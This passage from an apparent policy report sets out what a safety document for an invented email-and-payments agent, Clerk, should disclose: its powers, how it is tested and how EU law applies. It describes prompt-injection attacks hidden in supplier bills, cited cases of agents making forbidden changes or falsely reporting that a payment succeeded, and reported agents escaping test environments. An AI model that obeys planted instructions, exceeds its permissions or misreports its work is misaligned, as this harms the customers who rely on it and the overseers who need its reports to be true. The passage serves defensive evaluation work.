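| Subject | Oriel (model) | Stanchion (platform) | Marlpit (agent) | Ashdown (customer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Model snapshot and retirement date | Scaffold version | The combination it released | Whether it has installed the update |
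| Uses | Uses its terms forbid | Uses its terms forbid | What it built Clerk for | What its staff use Clerk for |
| Tools and rights | Nothing | Which restrictions its code can enforce | The most Clerk can do | What it has connected and allowed |
| Data | How long it keeps the text it receives | Where it stores logs | What Clerk remembers | Whose data the mailbox contains |
| Autonomy, confirmations, limits | Nothing | Whether code enforces them | Default settings | Settings it has changed |
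| Stop and undo | Nothing | How fast a running task halts | What happens to unfinished work | Who is on hand to stop it |
| Identification | Nothing | Whether it can sign requests | The notice Clerk adds to emails | Whether it has removed the notice |
| Failures | Weaknesses of the model | Faults in the scaffold | Faults in Clerk | What went wrong at the firm |
| Contact | A contact for Marlpit | A contact for Marlpit | A contact for users | A contact for suppliers and staff |

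Marlpit should publish the document because it chose the combination and sells it under its own name. The document should separate the controls that Stanchion supplies from those Marlpit built itself. Saying only that Clerk runs on a secure platform is not enough, since platforms differ in what they provide. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), OpenAI's toolkit for building agents comes with guardrails and tracing, but leaves the deployer to enforce rules on individual actions. Anthropic's comes with a permission system, but leaves the deployer to build a record of where data came from and went.

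Nobody can expect a joinery with twelve staff to write a safety document, but Marlpit's software already holds Ashdown's settings and could produce a dated sheet from them. The sheet would list the connected mailbox, the spending caps, any confirmations Ashdown has switched off, and the employee responsible for Clerk. That employee's name matters because Bradshaw's imaginary purchasing agent had no named sponsor, and Elsayed and Jones's interviewees feared agents without an owner who could stop them. Together, Marlpit's document and Ashdown's sheet would describe the agent as Ashdown runs it.

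This arrangement depends on Marlpit knowing the most that Clerk can do. If customers could connect any tool that supports the Model Context Protocol, Marlpit could no longer state a maximum. The accurate entry would then be "the customer decides", and readers would have to rely on the sheet.

Marlpit should refer to its suppliers' documents, not paraphrase them. An adequate reference would be: "For the model's resistance to harmful requests, see the Oriel 4 System Card, version 1.3, chapter 5. Marlpit relies on these results and has not repeated the tests." Marlpit should also keep a copy of the card in case Oriel revises or removes it. "See Oriel's website" is inadequate because the reader cannot tell which claims Marlpit depends on. Mavračić's Policy Card has a references section that identifies related model cards, data cards and system cards.

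A reference does not oblige the other company to do anything. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly notes that the Agent-to-Agent protocol leaves out the legal relationship between the organisations whose agents it connects. Whatever the law requires of suppliers, Marlpit needs contracts in which Oriel and Stanchion promise to warn it of changes.

Information can still get lost as it passes from one party to the next. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces the flow of information about hiring software from the model's developer to the software company, then to the personnel department and finally to the job applicants. The software company depends on what the developer passes on, though a written agreement can require more than the minimum. If Oriel refused to answer a question, Marlpit should write "Oriel has not told us" rather than leave a blank,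 which could mean that Marlpit had never asked.

### Which changes require a new version

An accurate document may soon become outdated. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for language-model applications, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) observe that providers update models, safety layers and instructions after release, while deployers change the data and prompts. The system a regulator inspects may therefore differ from the one running a week later.

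Marlpit should publish a new version whenever it changes one of these:

- the model, including a new snapshot under the same name
- a tool, including a change made by the outside company that runs it
- a permission, for example if Clerk could send files it had only been able to read
- a default setting, such as the £250 threshold or the time Clerk keeps its notes
- the scaffold or its standing instructions

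Instructions belong on this list because, in Reflection's tests, one short rule made an agent much harder to hijack. Deleting such a rule could be as dangerous as adding a tool. It may also be unclear which earlier test results still apply to a new version.

When the document must be updated should depend on whether a change gives the agent more power. If Marlpit wanted Clerk to pay new suppliers, it should publish the revised document first and leave the feature off until each customer accepts it. If it lowered a spending cap, it could update the document the same day. Marlpit should disclose a newly discovered failure without waiting for the next release, and could do so in a dated entry.

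Version numbers can show customers how much has changed. Mavračić's Policy Cards have three-part version numbers, and each card states the dates when its validity starts and ends. Marlpit could change the first number only when Clerk's powers increase, so that Ashdown would know to reread the document when it saw version 4.0.0. An expiry date would protect customers if Marlpit stopped maintaining the document.

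Developers who change their software every day would not have to update the document each time, because most changes do not affect any of these fields. A program could compare the settings before and after each release and flag the changes that do. Changes by other companies are harder to catch, but Marlpit can ask Oriel for a fixed snapshot of the model and have the scaffold reject any tool that is not on an approved list. If Oriel offers no fixed snapshot, the entry should read "Oriel may change this model without notice."

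Each change Ashdown makes requires a new settings sheet with the date and the name of whoever approved it, but not a new version from Marlpit.

### A one-page summary and a technical file

Elsayed and Jones describe two groups of readers inside large companies. Executives use an agent card to see who owns an agent and what the main risks are, while builders and security staff need the details to assess the agent and restrict it. A small firm like Ashdown may have no security staff at all, so many of Marlpit's customers would read only the first page. It could be as short as this:

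> Clerk reads your supplier mailbox, files bills and pays suppliers you already use. It can pay up to £250 at a time, and £1,000 a day, without asking. It asks before sending a message or an invoice, or booking travel. It cannot change bank details. Nobody can recall an email once Clerk has sent it. Oriel, the company behind the AI model, receives the emails Clerk reads and keeps them for 30 days. Clerk sometimes misreads bills that use two currencies. To stop it, press Stop on the home screen, then check your bank for payments already on their way.

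A summary alone would give a security specialist nothing to check, and Marlpit could leave out anything embarrassing, though it would be easy to write and people might read it. A technical file alone would satisfy the specialist, but few office managers would open it.

Marlpit should publish both and produce them from the same entries, so that they cannot contradict each other. Companies would otherwise fill the summary page with certificates, so a standard should also require it to cover what the agent does without asking, the most it can spend, which actions nobody can undo, who receives the data, the worst known failure and how to stop the agent.

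Shi and DiFranzo propose something similar for records of individual actions, with separate views of the same record for users, developers, auditors and affected people. They studied only documents, so their work cannot show whether readers would understand such a page. Marlpit could test this by giving the page to a few customers and asking them how much Clerk can pay without approval.

### What a company may withhold

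A dishonest supplier who read the £250 threshold in the summary would know to send false bills for £249. But customers need the figure, and the supplier could also learn it by opening a Marlpit account. A better protection than withholding it is to publish the default, let each customer choose a private threshold, and keep the daily cap in case someone guesses that threshold.

Staufer and colleagues considered a similar risk when they published their survey, since a list of missing safeguards might guide attackers to weak products. They decided the benefits outweighed the risk because they reported only what was already public. A developer faces a harder decision because it also knows about flaws that nobody else has found.

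Marlpit can reasonably withhold the methods behind an attack or a defence. These include the text of successful attacks, details of any weakness it has not yet fixed, the signs its fraud monitor checks for and the exact wording of its instructions. It should also leave out the logs and the names of affected customers. Trade secrecy can cover how the scaffold plans a task, which a competitor might copy.

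Marlpit should not keep Clerk's powers secret, because customers have to grant them. It can usually give customers a useful warning even about a weakness it hasn't fixed. For example, it could tell them to switch off automatic payments until the next version, without explaining how the attack works.

If an entry is withheld, the document should still list it and say why. FactSheets allow an entry that says only "Proprietary", which doesn't give readers enough to judge the reason. Marlpit could write, "Withheld until 15 January 2027: details of a weakness in how Clerk reads attachments. Stanchion has seen them and is preparing a fix." By giving a date, Marlpit would commit to publishing the details by then or explaining the delay.

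Marlpit may share more with business customers under a confidentiality agreement, as HubSpot does. But a plumber who only receives Clerk's emails will never sign one, so the entries on identification, known failures and redress have to be public.

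## Which tests should the document report, and how?

Ashdown Joinery can learn from the list of powers that Clerk pays suppliers, but it needs test results to learn how often Clerk pays the wrong amount or obeys an instruction hidden in a bill.

MLCommons (2025), an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, asked its community what evaluations someone would need before launching an agent that can place an order or issue a refund. *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025), the consortium's first answer, puts the tests in order. Testers should first check that the agent can do the task, and then that it stays within that task. Next they examine whether it protects confidential data, leaves the user in control and copes with unusual situations, and finally whether it resists attackers. This order saves effort, since few people care how secure an agent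 is if it can't do its job. But the ladder lists principles and does not yet have validated measures, so a company like Marlpit needs formulas from elsewhere.

### Seven measures

The results below are invented, like Clerk itself.

| Measure | Formula | Clerk 3.2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Tasks completed correctly ÷ tasks attempted, with no attack | 352 of 400 (88%) |
| Success under attack | Attacked tasks still completed correctly ÷ attacked tasks | 332 of 400 (83%) |
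| Attack success rate | Attacks that produced the action the attacker wanted ÷ attacks that reached the agent | 12 of 400 (3%) |
| Unauthorised-action rate | Ordinary tasks with at least one forbidden action ÷ ordinary tasks | 6 of 400 (1.5%) |
| Confirmation rate | Risky actions for which the agent asked first ÷ risky actions attempted | 500 of 500 (100%) |
| Data leakage rate | Tasks in which data reached the wrong person ÷ tasks in which it could have | 0 of 300 (0%) |
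| Recovery rate | Errors the agent corrected, or stopped and reported ÷ errors the testers introduced | 45 of 60 (75%) |

**Task success.** A convincing final message does not prove that the agent did the work. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) gives each task its own checks on the agent's actions, its replies and the final state of the records. Each check scores 1 or 0, and the task's score is their product, so one failed check fails the task. In one run, an agent processed a $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply and sequence of actions passed, and only the check on the customer's loyalty balance failed, because the balance was 310 points instead of 155. Clerk could also pay a bill twice and describe the payment just as convincingly.

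**Task success under attack.** An agent that stops working whenever it sees something suspicious would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) therefore separately scores whether the agent still used the tools its legitimate task required. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also measures success on the user's tasks with and without attacks.

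**Attack success rate.** The formula counts only attacks that reached the agent, because a hidden instruction in a file the agent never opened would otherwise count as one it resisted. The rate also depends on which attacks are used. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared standard attacks with ones whose goal stays close to the user's request, such as changing the start time in a workshop announcement from 10 am to 11 am. On language tasks, with three attempts allowed per task, 3.2% of the standard attacks succeeded against a model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 36.7% of those that aimed for a plausible error. Marlpit should therefore test whether a hidden line can change the amount on a bill, as well as whether it can make Clerk forward bank statements.

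A low rate of successful attacks can also reflect the agent's lack of skill. Chaudhuri (2025), in *Privacy and Security Challenges in AI Agents*, uses the phrase "security by incompetence" for agents that try to carry out an attacker's request but fail. A more capable model could make such an agent more dangerous, so Marlpit should also report how often Clerk started to follow an attacker's request.

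**Unauthorised-action rate.** Agents break rules even when no one is attacking them. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. In 11.1% of conversations without added safeguards, the agent changed a record when the policy allowed no change, for example by cancelling a booking that the customer had no right to cancel. The rate was 19.3% for the airline and 0.8% for the shop, so a single average would have understated the airline's rate and overstated the shop's.

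Im also found that the usual way of grading such conversations misses these failures. Human annotators confirmed 11 forbidden changes in a sample, and an AI judge that read the transcripts passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on what other information it had. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice, even though it was wrong about these cases. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether a change should have happened with whether one did. However, the program needs the right answer in advance, and it would not detect the error if Clerk made a permitted payment of the wrong amount.

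**Confirmation rate.** McGregor and colleagues want agents to get explicit consent before significant or irreversible actions. Testers should decide which actions count as risky before testing starts, or a developer could leave out the ones its agent failed to ask about. If code enforces the confirmations, as in Clerk, any result below 100% indicates a bug. If the model decides when to ask, the rate measures its judgement. An agent that asked before every trivial step would also score 100%, so the document should also give the number of unnecessary requests.

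The difficult part of reporting a **data leakage rate** is choosing the denominator. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes in which three models did 12 ordinary tasks with no attacker. An agent that never sends an email cannot leak data in one, so the institutes marked such checks "not applicable" and left them out of the safety score. For one model in the Korean tests, 19.1% of the checks were not applicable. Its safety score was 80.2%, but would have been 84.0% if those checks had counted as passes.

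To measure the **recovery rate**, testers have to cause errors on purpose, for instance by making the bank connection time out just after Clerk has scheduled a payment. Clerk should then check whether the payment exists before trying again. Baek and colleagues describe a flight-booking task in which an agent clicked "Pay" and announced that the payment had gone through without looking at the resulting page. The browser was still on the payment page. The agent then added two flights to the user's calendar as confirmed. A tester who relied on the agent's final message would have recorded a success.

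### What current benchmarks simulate

Most customer-service tests still follow the design of tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark whose original scores are now out of date. In its airline version, an agent changes bookings in a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations while a second model plays the customer. Its 2025 successor, tau2-bench, added telephone support, in which the simulated customer can also take actions, such as switching off airplane mode.

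CRM-Agent-Bench, released in December 2026 by researchers at Salesforce, is more demanding. It has 555 tasks in nine areas of business, including retail, travel, payments and customer support. Sixteen systems completed between 64.3% and 83.6% of the tasks, with Gemini 3.8 Flash in the lead. Customer support was by far the hardest area, with an average of 56.4%. Explicit prohibitions applied in 165 of the tasks. Systems respected all the prohibitions in 91.2% of runs on these tasks, but both respected them and completed the task in only 66.8%.

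Banerjee and colleagues also ran the whole benchmark three times. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 85.5% of tasks on average, but only 78.2% in all three runs. The lower figure is more informative for a business that handles the same request every day.

*FraudBench* (2026) covers a different danger, in which a fraudulent customer calls a banking agent and tries to get it to do something unsafe. To handle the call correctly, the agent may need to refuse or pass the case to a person.

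For office work, the tests by Baek and colleagues are the closest to an embedded agent. They include welcoming new employees, scheduling meetings, answering questions about late deliveries and processing refunds, with tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. Agents completed between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs with no error and no leak, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute. In the delivery task, a pushy customer asked for suppliers' names and prices. In Singapore's tests of this task, two of the three models did everything required, but none of their runs was fully safe.

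Vending-Bench tests agents on longer tasks. The agent runs a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock from wholesalers by email and setting prices. The Vending-Bench paper reported that even the best models had very uneven results, and that small misunderstandings about deliveries could send an agent into a long spiral of errors.

Older browsing tests, such as WebArena (2023) and OSWorld (2024), mainly measured whether an agent finished a task on a website or computer. Newer ones also examine how the agent behaves during the task. AgentDAM tests whether a browsing agent uses only the personal data its task requires, and Chaudhuri reports that agents leaked sensitive information irrelevant to the task. Loyal Agent Evals compares agents' behaviour with a fiduciary's legal duty of loyalty in 40 consumer and 7 business scenarios.

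None of these benchmarks combines a supplier mailbox, a ledger, a bank connection and a travel site, so Marlpit would have to build some of its own tests. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) recommends that experts in the field write or specify the tasks, and that the results help diagnose failures instead of giving only an average. For Clerk, this means asking bookkeepers which mistakes cost them the most.

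### MLCommons' list of privacy risks

Marlpit may eventually be able to use a shared test for data leaks. On 1 October 2026, MLCommons published the first draft of its Agent Privacy Risk Taxonomy. The 15-page draft lists 25 ways agents can mishandle personal information, grouped into five domains (Rijo, 2026, *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents*). It also sets out a six-stage method for tracing an incident from its trigger to the resulting harm.

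Earlier privacy work mostly studied what a model had memorised and might repeat, while the new list covers what an agent collects, keeps and passes on. That is the right focus for a product like Clerk, which could send a supplier's bank details to a hotel and still show a harmless answer on the screen.

The draft is open for comment and nobody has to follow it. MLCommons aims to build benchmarks on it in 2027, so no company can yet cite a score. Marlpit could use the list now to find risks it had not thought of. It could also use the five kinds of failure that Baek and colleagues tested:

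- not recognising sensitive data, such as a password in an attachment
- sending information to the wrong audience
- breaking an explicit policy
- collecting or sharing more than the task needs
- opening records outside the task

### What 12 successes in 400 attacks can show

Clerk's 3% attack success rate is an estimate. If Marlpit had written 400 other attacks of the same kind, it might have counted 8 successes or 17. A 95% interval shows the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The method for calculating it would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated tests.

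The Wilson interval is a good choice for small rates. With *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of attacks and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For *p* = 0.03 and *n* = 400, this gives about 1.7% to 5.2%, so the true rate could be almost twice the published one. Suppose version 3.3 then allowed only 6 successes in 400. The new interval would run from 0.7% to 3.2%, which overlaps the first. A difference of this size could easily be due to chance, so it would not be enough for Marlpit to advertise that it had halved the risk.

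The same arithmetic applies to ordinary performance. In CRM-Agent-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 83.6% on 555 tasks. The interval around that score is about 80% to 86%, which contains the scores of all eight leading systems. Its lead is probably real, since it came first in all three rounds, but a buyer should not choose between the top systems based on one round's scores.

A result of zero needs the most care. Clerk leaked nothing in 300 trials, but if its true leakage rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials would still be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a rate near 1% is plausible. At that rate, and at its limit of 50 replies a day, Clerk could draft a leak every other day, which the user would have to notice before approving the message. The upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, so Marlpit would need about 3,000 clean trials to lower that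 limit to 0.1%.

*LivePI* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0% for an agent with a two-layer defence. It rightly also reports how much the defence interfered with 123 ordinary tasks, with a review rate of 0.89% and a block rate of 0.11%. Readers should check the number and variety of attacks before taking the 0% as a guarantee.

### How a small risk grows with repeated attempts

An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. At Clerk's measured rate of 3%, the chance is 95%. A document that gives only the rate per attempt makes the agent look much safer than it is against a persistent attacker. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* therefore also reports the share of test cases in which at least one of *N* attempts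 worked.

Marlpit should measure that share directly, because real attempts are rarely independent. In NIST's tests, 25 attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, while independent attempts would have raised it to almost 100%. Some attacks worked quickly, and others kept failing no matter how often the testers repeated them.

Suppose Marlpit had written only 40 hidden instructions and tried each one ten times. The 12 successes might all come from two instructions that worked six times each. The average success rate would still be 3%, but the interval of 1.7% to 5.2% would be wrong, because Marlpit would have sampled 40 attacks, not 400. It would be better to report that 2 of the 40 instructions worked, or 5%, with an interval of about 1.4% to 16.5%. An attacker who found one of those two would succeed 60% of the time on the first try and 84% of the time within two tries.

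Independence can fail in either direction:

- An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts.
- A mail filter that blocks the sender after three suspicious messages will keep the risk lower.
- If Clerk's memory keeps planted text, one success may make later ones easier.
- If 1,000 customers run the same version, an attack that works on one of them will probably work on many of the others on the same day.

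The interval also covers only attacks like those in the test, not new methods such as those NIST developed against an unchanged agent.

### The conditions behind a score

Researchers often omit details that others need to interpret their results. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their tests. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four papers on older benchmarks without agents. One person did all the scoring, so the exact figures are uncertain, but none of the eight papers disclosed what it cost to run the models.

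An agent safety document should state eight conditions next to every score.

| Condition | Clerk's entry | What a missing entry could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Clerk 3.2.0 with Oriel 4 (snapshot of 2 October 2026) and Stanchion 7.1; test set 1.4 | An older product or an easier test |
| Tools | Working copies of the mailbox, ledger, bank connection and travel site, with made-up data | A send tool that was switched off |
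| Permissions | The defaults in this document | Read-only access |
| Safeguards | Spending caps and injection filter on; simulated user approves every request. With the filter off, 31 of 400 attacks succeeded. | Protections that customers do not have |
| Attacker effort | 400 different hidden instructions, one attempt each, by staff who knew Clerk's tools and had seen earlier results | Attacks that every developer already blocks |
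| Number of runs | 400 attacked, 400 ordinary, 300 with confidential data, 60 with planted errors; none discarded | A lucky result |
| Grader | A program compares the final records with the correct ones; two people read every failure and 100 other runs | An AI judge that passes forbidden actions |
| Tester | Marlpit's own staff | A company marking its own work |

The document should report the version of each test as well as the version of the agent. *MAD-OPD* (2026) used a release of tau2-bench with fixes to more than 75 airline and retail tasks. The benchmark kept its name, so someone comparing an old score with a new one might credit the agent for a gain that came from the corrected tasks.

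The entry on safeguards should report how the test handled confirmations. Clerk asks before every reply, so a hijacked reply can do harm only if somebody approves it. Marlpit's simulated user approves everything, so the test measures how the agent performs with a careless customer. If the simulated user had rejected every suspicious message, the attack success rate would have been lower, but it would have depended mostly on how the tester thought a careful customer would behave.

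Reporting results with the safeguards on and off helps readers see how much each one contributes. Im added checks meant to stop forbidden changes and found that they did not significantly reduce those changes. In the cases Im traced, the checks rejected valid requests because the summary they used left out facts such as an order's status. A company that listed such checks as a safeguard without testing them could be claiming protection that its product lacks.

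### Why scores from different set-ups cannot be ranked

The Singapore and Korean institutes ran nearly the same test. They used the same three models, tasks, scoring criteria and AI judge, but each built its own scaffold and test environment. The table shows the share of correctness checks each model passed on the six tasks designed in Korea.

| Model | Singapore's set-up | Korea's set-up |
|---|---|---|
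| A | 86.4% | 90.2% |
| B | 93.5% | 84.5% |
| C | 89.7% | 74.2% |

Model A came last in Singapore's tests and first in Korea's. Singapore's institute left out 8 of Model C's 60 runs because they did not finish within its limit, while Korea's left out none, which may explain part of Model C's drop. The two public institutes planned their tests together and still got opposite rankings, so results from two competing software companies are far less comparable.

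If a rival of Marlpit published an attack success rate of 1%, its agent might be safer than Clerk, or its test might have been less demanding. The rival might have used only well-known attacks, allowed a single attempt, counted only stolen money or tested an agent that could not send email. Readers cannot correct for these differences because nobody knows how much each one changed the score. Using a benchmark with the same name does not solve the problem, since Google's and Browserbase's WebVoyager scores for the same Gemini model differ.

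To rank two products fairly, one tester must run both through the same tasks and attacks, with the same number of attempts and the same grader. Each product should keep its own scaffold and default safeguards, since those are part of what the customer buys. CRM-Agent-Bench meets most of these conditions, but its main results come from running different models in one standard scaffold. Those results can help Marlpit choose a model, but Ashdown still wouldn't know whether Clerk is safer than another accounting agent.

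Marlpit can still compare Clerk with its own earlier versions. It should rerun a fixed set of tests on each release and report results from any new attacks separately. Otherwise, a rise from 3% to 6% could mean that Clerk has become weaker or that Marlpit's testers have become better at attacking it.

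## Which EU and UK rules could require the document?

Neither the EU nor the UK requires Marlpit to publish a safety document about Clerk. Several laws would make Marlpit or its suppliers write parts of one, but most of that paperwork goes to a regulator or a business customer, or stays in the company's files. The EU has a law specifically for AI, and how much a company must document depends mainly on what its system is for. The UK has no equivalent, so its regulators apply existing consumer, data protection and financial law to agents.

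The EU AI Act covers anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market. If Marlpit sold Clerk in Ireland as well as in Britain, the Act would apply even with all Marlpit's offices in Leeds.

### What the model's developer must hand over

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that companies build on them. Oriel supplies Clerk's model, so under Article 53 it must keep a technical file that the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, can request. It must also give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. Only the summary has to be public, and Ashdown could learn nothing about Clerk from it.

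The information for companies like Marlpit is more useful. Annex XII requires details such as the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, how it interacts with other software, the size of input it accepts and where its training data came from, but it does not list test results. Oriel must give Marlpit "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Marlpit could argue that this includes how often hidden instructions hijack it, but Oriel could reply that the annex does not list such a figure.

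Developers of the most powerful models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must attack the model in tests, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. To show that they comply, most large developers follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which experts drew up for the Commission in 2025. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in July 2025.

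A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter sends the AI Office a model report before release, covering its risk assessment, safeguards and test results. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer could write a thorough report without mentioning much smaller problems, such as an email agent that pays a false invoice. The public gets at most a summary, which the developer must publish only if it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The developer may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

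### Why most agents escape the high-risk rules

The Act's heaviest documentation duties apply to high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a machine or medical device, or if its intended use is listed in Annex III. Annex III covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. It does not list booking trains, sending invoices or answering email.

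An agent's autonomy and permissions do not affect this classification. The high-risk rules cover a program that scores job applicants, even if it cannot send an email, but not an agent that could empty a company's bank account unsupervised. Lawmakers wrote the list with the sensible aim of protecting people from unfair decisions about their lives, but as a result the Act's strictest duties do not address the main danger of an embedded agent.

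A customer can bring the same agent within the rules by giving it a different job:

- **Hiring.** Annex III covers filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. An email agent that ranks the applicants in a mailbox would be high-risk. One that only arranges the interviews would probably not be, since the Act exempts narrow procedural tasks that pose no significant risk. The exemption never applies if the system profiles people.
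- **Managing staff.** The list includes monitoring employees' performance and allocating work according to their behaviour or personal traits. An accounting agent that reported which bookkeepers were slow to approve payments could qualify.
- **Credit.** The list covers assessing the creditworthiness of natural persons, with an exception for detecting fraud. Clerk could decide whether a limited company gets 30 days to pay without becoming high-risk. It could not do the same for a private customer who wants to pay for a kitchen in instalments.

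If Ashdown, a joinery with twelve staff, used Clerk to rank applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and would have to produce a technical file for regulators. Marlpit would have to give Ashdown information to help, unless it had clearly stated that customers must not turn Clerk into a high-risk system. One sentence under "excluded uses" would therefore release Marlpit from handing over its documentation. That is fair if Marlpit's code blocks the use, but much less fair if the sentence is hard to find in the terms and Clerk still ranks applicants when asked.

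It is still partly unclear which systems count as high-risk. According to the law firm Arendt, the Commission consulted on draft guidelines for classifying these systems from May until 23 July 2026.

### What a high-risk agent must document

If Marlpit did sell a version of Clerk for hiring, it would need a technical file covering the system's design, interaction with other software, test results, human oversight and changes over its lifetime. Marlpit would have to keep the file for ten years and show it to the authorities on request. The Act lets providers of most Annex III systems assess themselves, so usually nobody outside the company would check the file before the product went on sale.

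It would also have to write instructions for use, which are the closest thing in EU law to an agent safety document. Article 13 requires them to include:

- the provider's name and contact details
- the intended purpose and any foreseeable misuse that could cause harm
- the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested
- the measures for human oversight
- expected maintenance and updates
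- how the customer can collect and read the logs

The list does not include spending limits, the rights attached to each tool or whether anyone can undo an action. It also does not specify how to measure cybersecurity. Technical standards are supposed to settle that.

Providers of most Annex III systems must register them in a public EU database and upload the instructions. Once these rules apply, anyone will be able to read the test results of an agent that sorts CVs, but the Act doesn't give the public the same right for an agent that pays bills.

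### The dates after the 2026 amendments

That will take longer than lawmakers first planned. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final act corresponds to the text that the European Parliament (2026) adopted on 16 June. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text. Most of the dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the Commission's answers to common questions.

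| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, banned practices and AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people they face an AI; start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit |
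| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products such as machinery |

The Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *EU AI Act timeline* gives the December 2026 date, and Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, gives the date for AI in products. The amendments delayed the Annex III rules by 16 months from their original date of 2 August 2026. The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the delay as a general pause, since other parts of the Act already apply.

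The amendments also simplify documentation for small and medium-sized companies and for slightly larger ones called small mid-caps. A software company like Marlpit would probably benefit. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments expand the AI Office's enforcement role as well. The Office could already supervise a system whose provider had also built the model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Clerk's model and scaffold come from other companies, so a national authority would normally supervise Clerk.

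### Telling people that they face an AI

Most embedded agents do trigger one duty, under Article 50. If a system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. If Clerk answers a supplier by itself, the supplier should probably be told. If it only drafts a message that the office manager edits and sends, the duty is harder to apply, because the supplier is dealing with the manager.

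Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect, unless the tool only helps with ordinary editing. The law firm Cobalt reports that the Commission has published guidelines on Article 50 and that a voluntary code covers marking content.

Marlpit could meet the duty to inform people with one line at the foot of an email, without publishing any safety evidence.

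### Who can read each document

The table covers the AI Act's documents and those required by data protection and cybersecurity law, which also apply to agents outside the high-risk category.

| Document | Who writes it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Model's technical file | Oriel | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information on integrating the model | Oriel | Marlpit; authorities on request |
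| Summary of training content | Oriel | Everyone |
| Code of Practice model report | Oriel, if it has signed and its model poses systemic risk | AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
| High-risk technical file | Marlpit, for a hiring or credit product | Authorities |
| High-risk instructions for use | Marlpit, for a hiring or credit product | Customers, and usually everyone through the EU database |
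| Notice that an AI is involved | Marlpit | People who deal with Clerk |
| Data-protection impact assessment | Usually Ashdown, with Marlpit's help | Regulators; publication is optional |
| Cybersecurity file | Marlpit, if the product is covered | Authorities |
| Security information for users | Marlpit, if the product is covered | Users |

The Commission may soon use its access to the confidential documents. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was asking both companies how they contain and test their models. It also reported that some lawyers thought the Act did not apply to such tests because of an exemption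 for research.

An investigation could force the companies to explain incidents they have described only briefly in public. But it would concern how two developers test their models, and the Commission has to protect the trade secrets it receives, so a business that uses an email agent built on one of those models might learn little from it.

### Personal data and the Irish statement

An email agent reads personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to it whatever its risk class under the AI Act. If the processing is likely to create a high risk for people, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data must carry out an impact assessment first. For Clerk, that organisation would usually be Ashdown. The assessment has to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, and set out the risks and the measures to address them.

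Much of this would also belong in an agent safety document, particularly the list of data the agent can reach. But Ashdown would have to ask Marlpit for most of it, and neither has to publish the assessment, though European regulators encourage organisations to publish at least a summary. An impact assessment also concerns risks to people's rights, so it might cover leaked bank details thoroughly and barely mention a duplicate payment to a supplier.

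Privacy notices do reach the people concerned, and they must normally say who receives the data and for what purpose. People who write to an agent's user are a harder case. Ireland's Data Protection Commission warns in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026) that they probably don't know an agent may read their messages. The Irish regulator is important because it leads the EU's supervision of many global technology companies.

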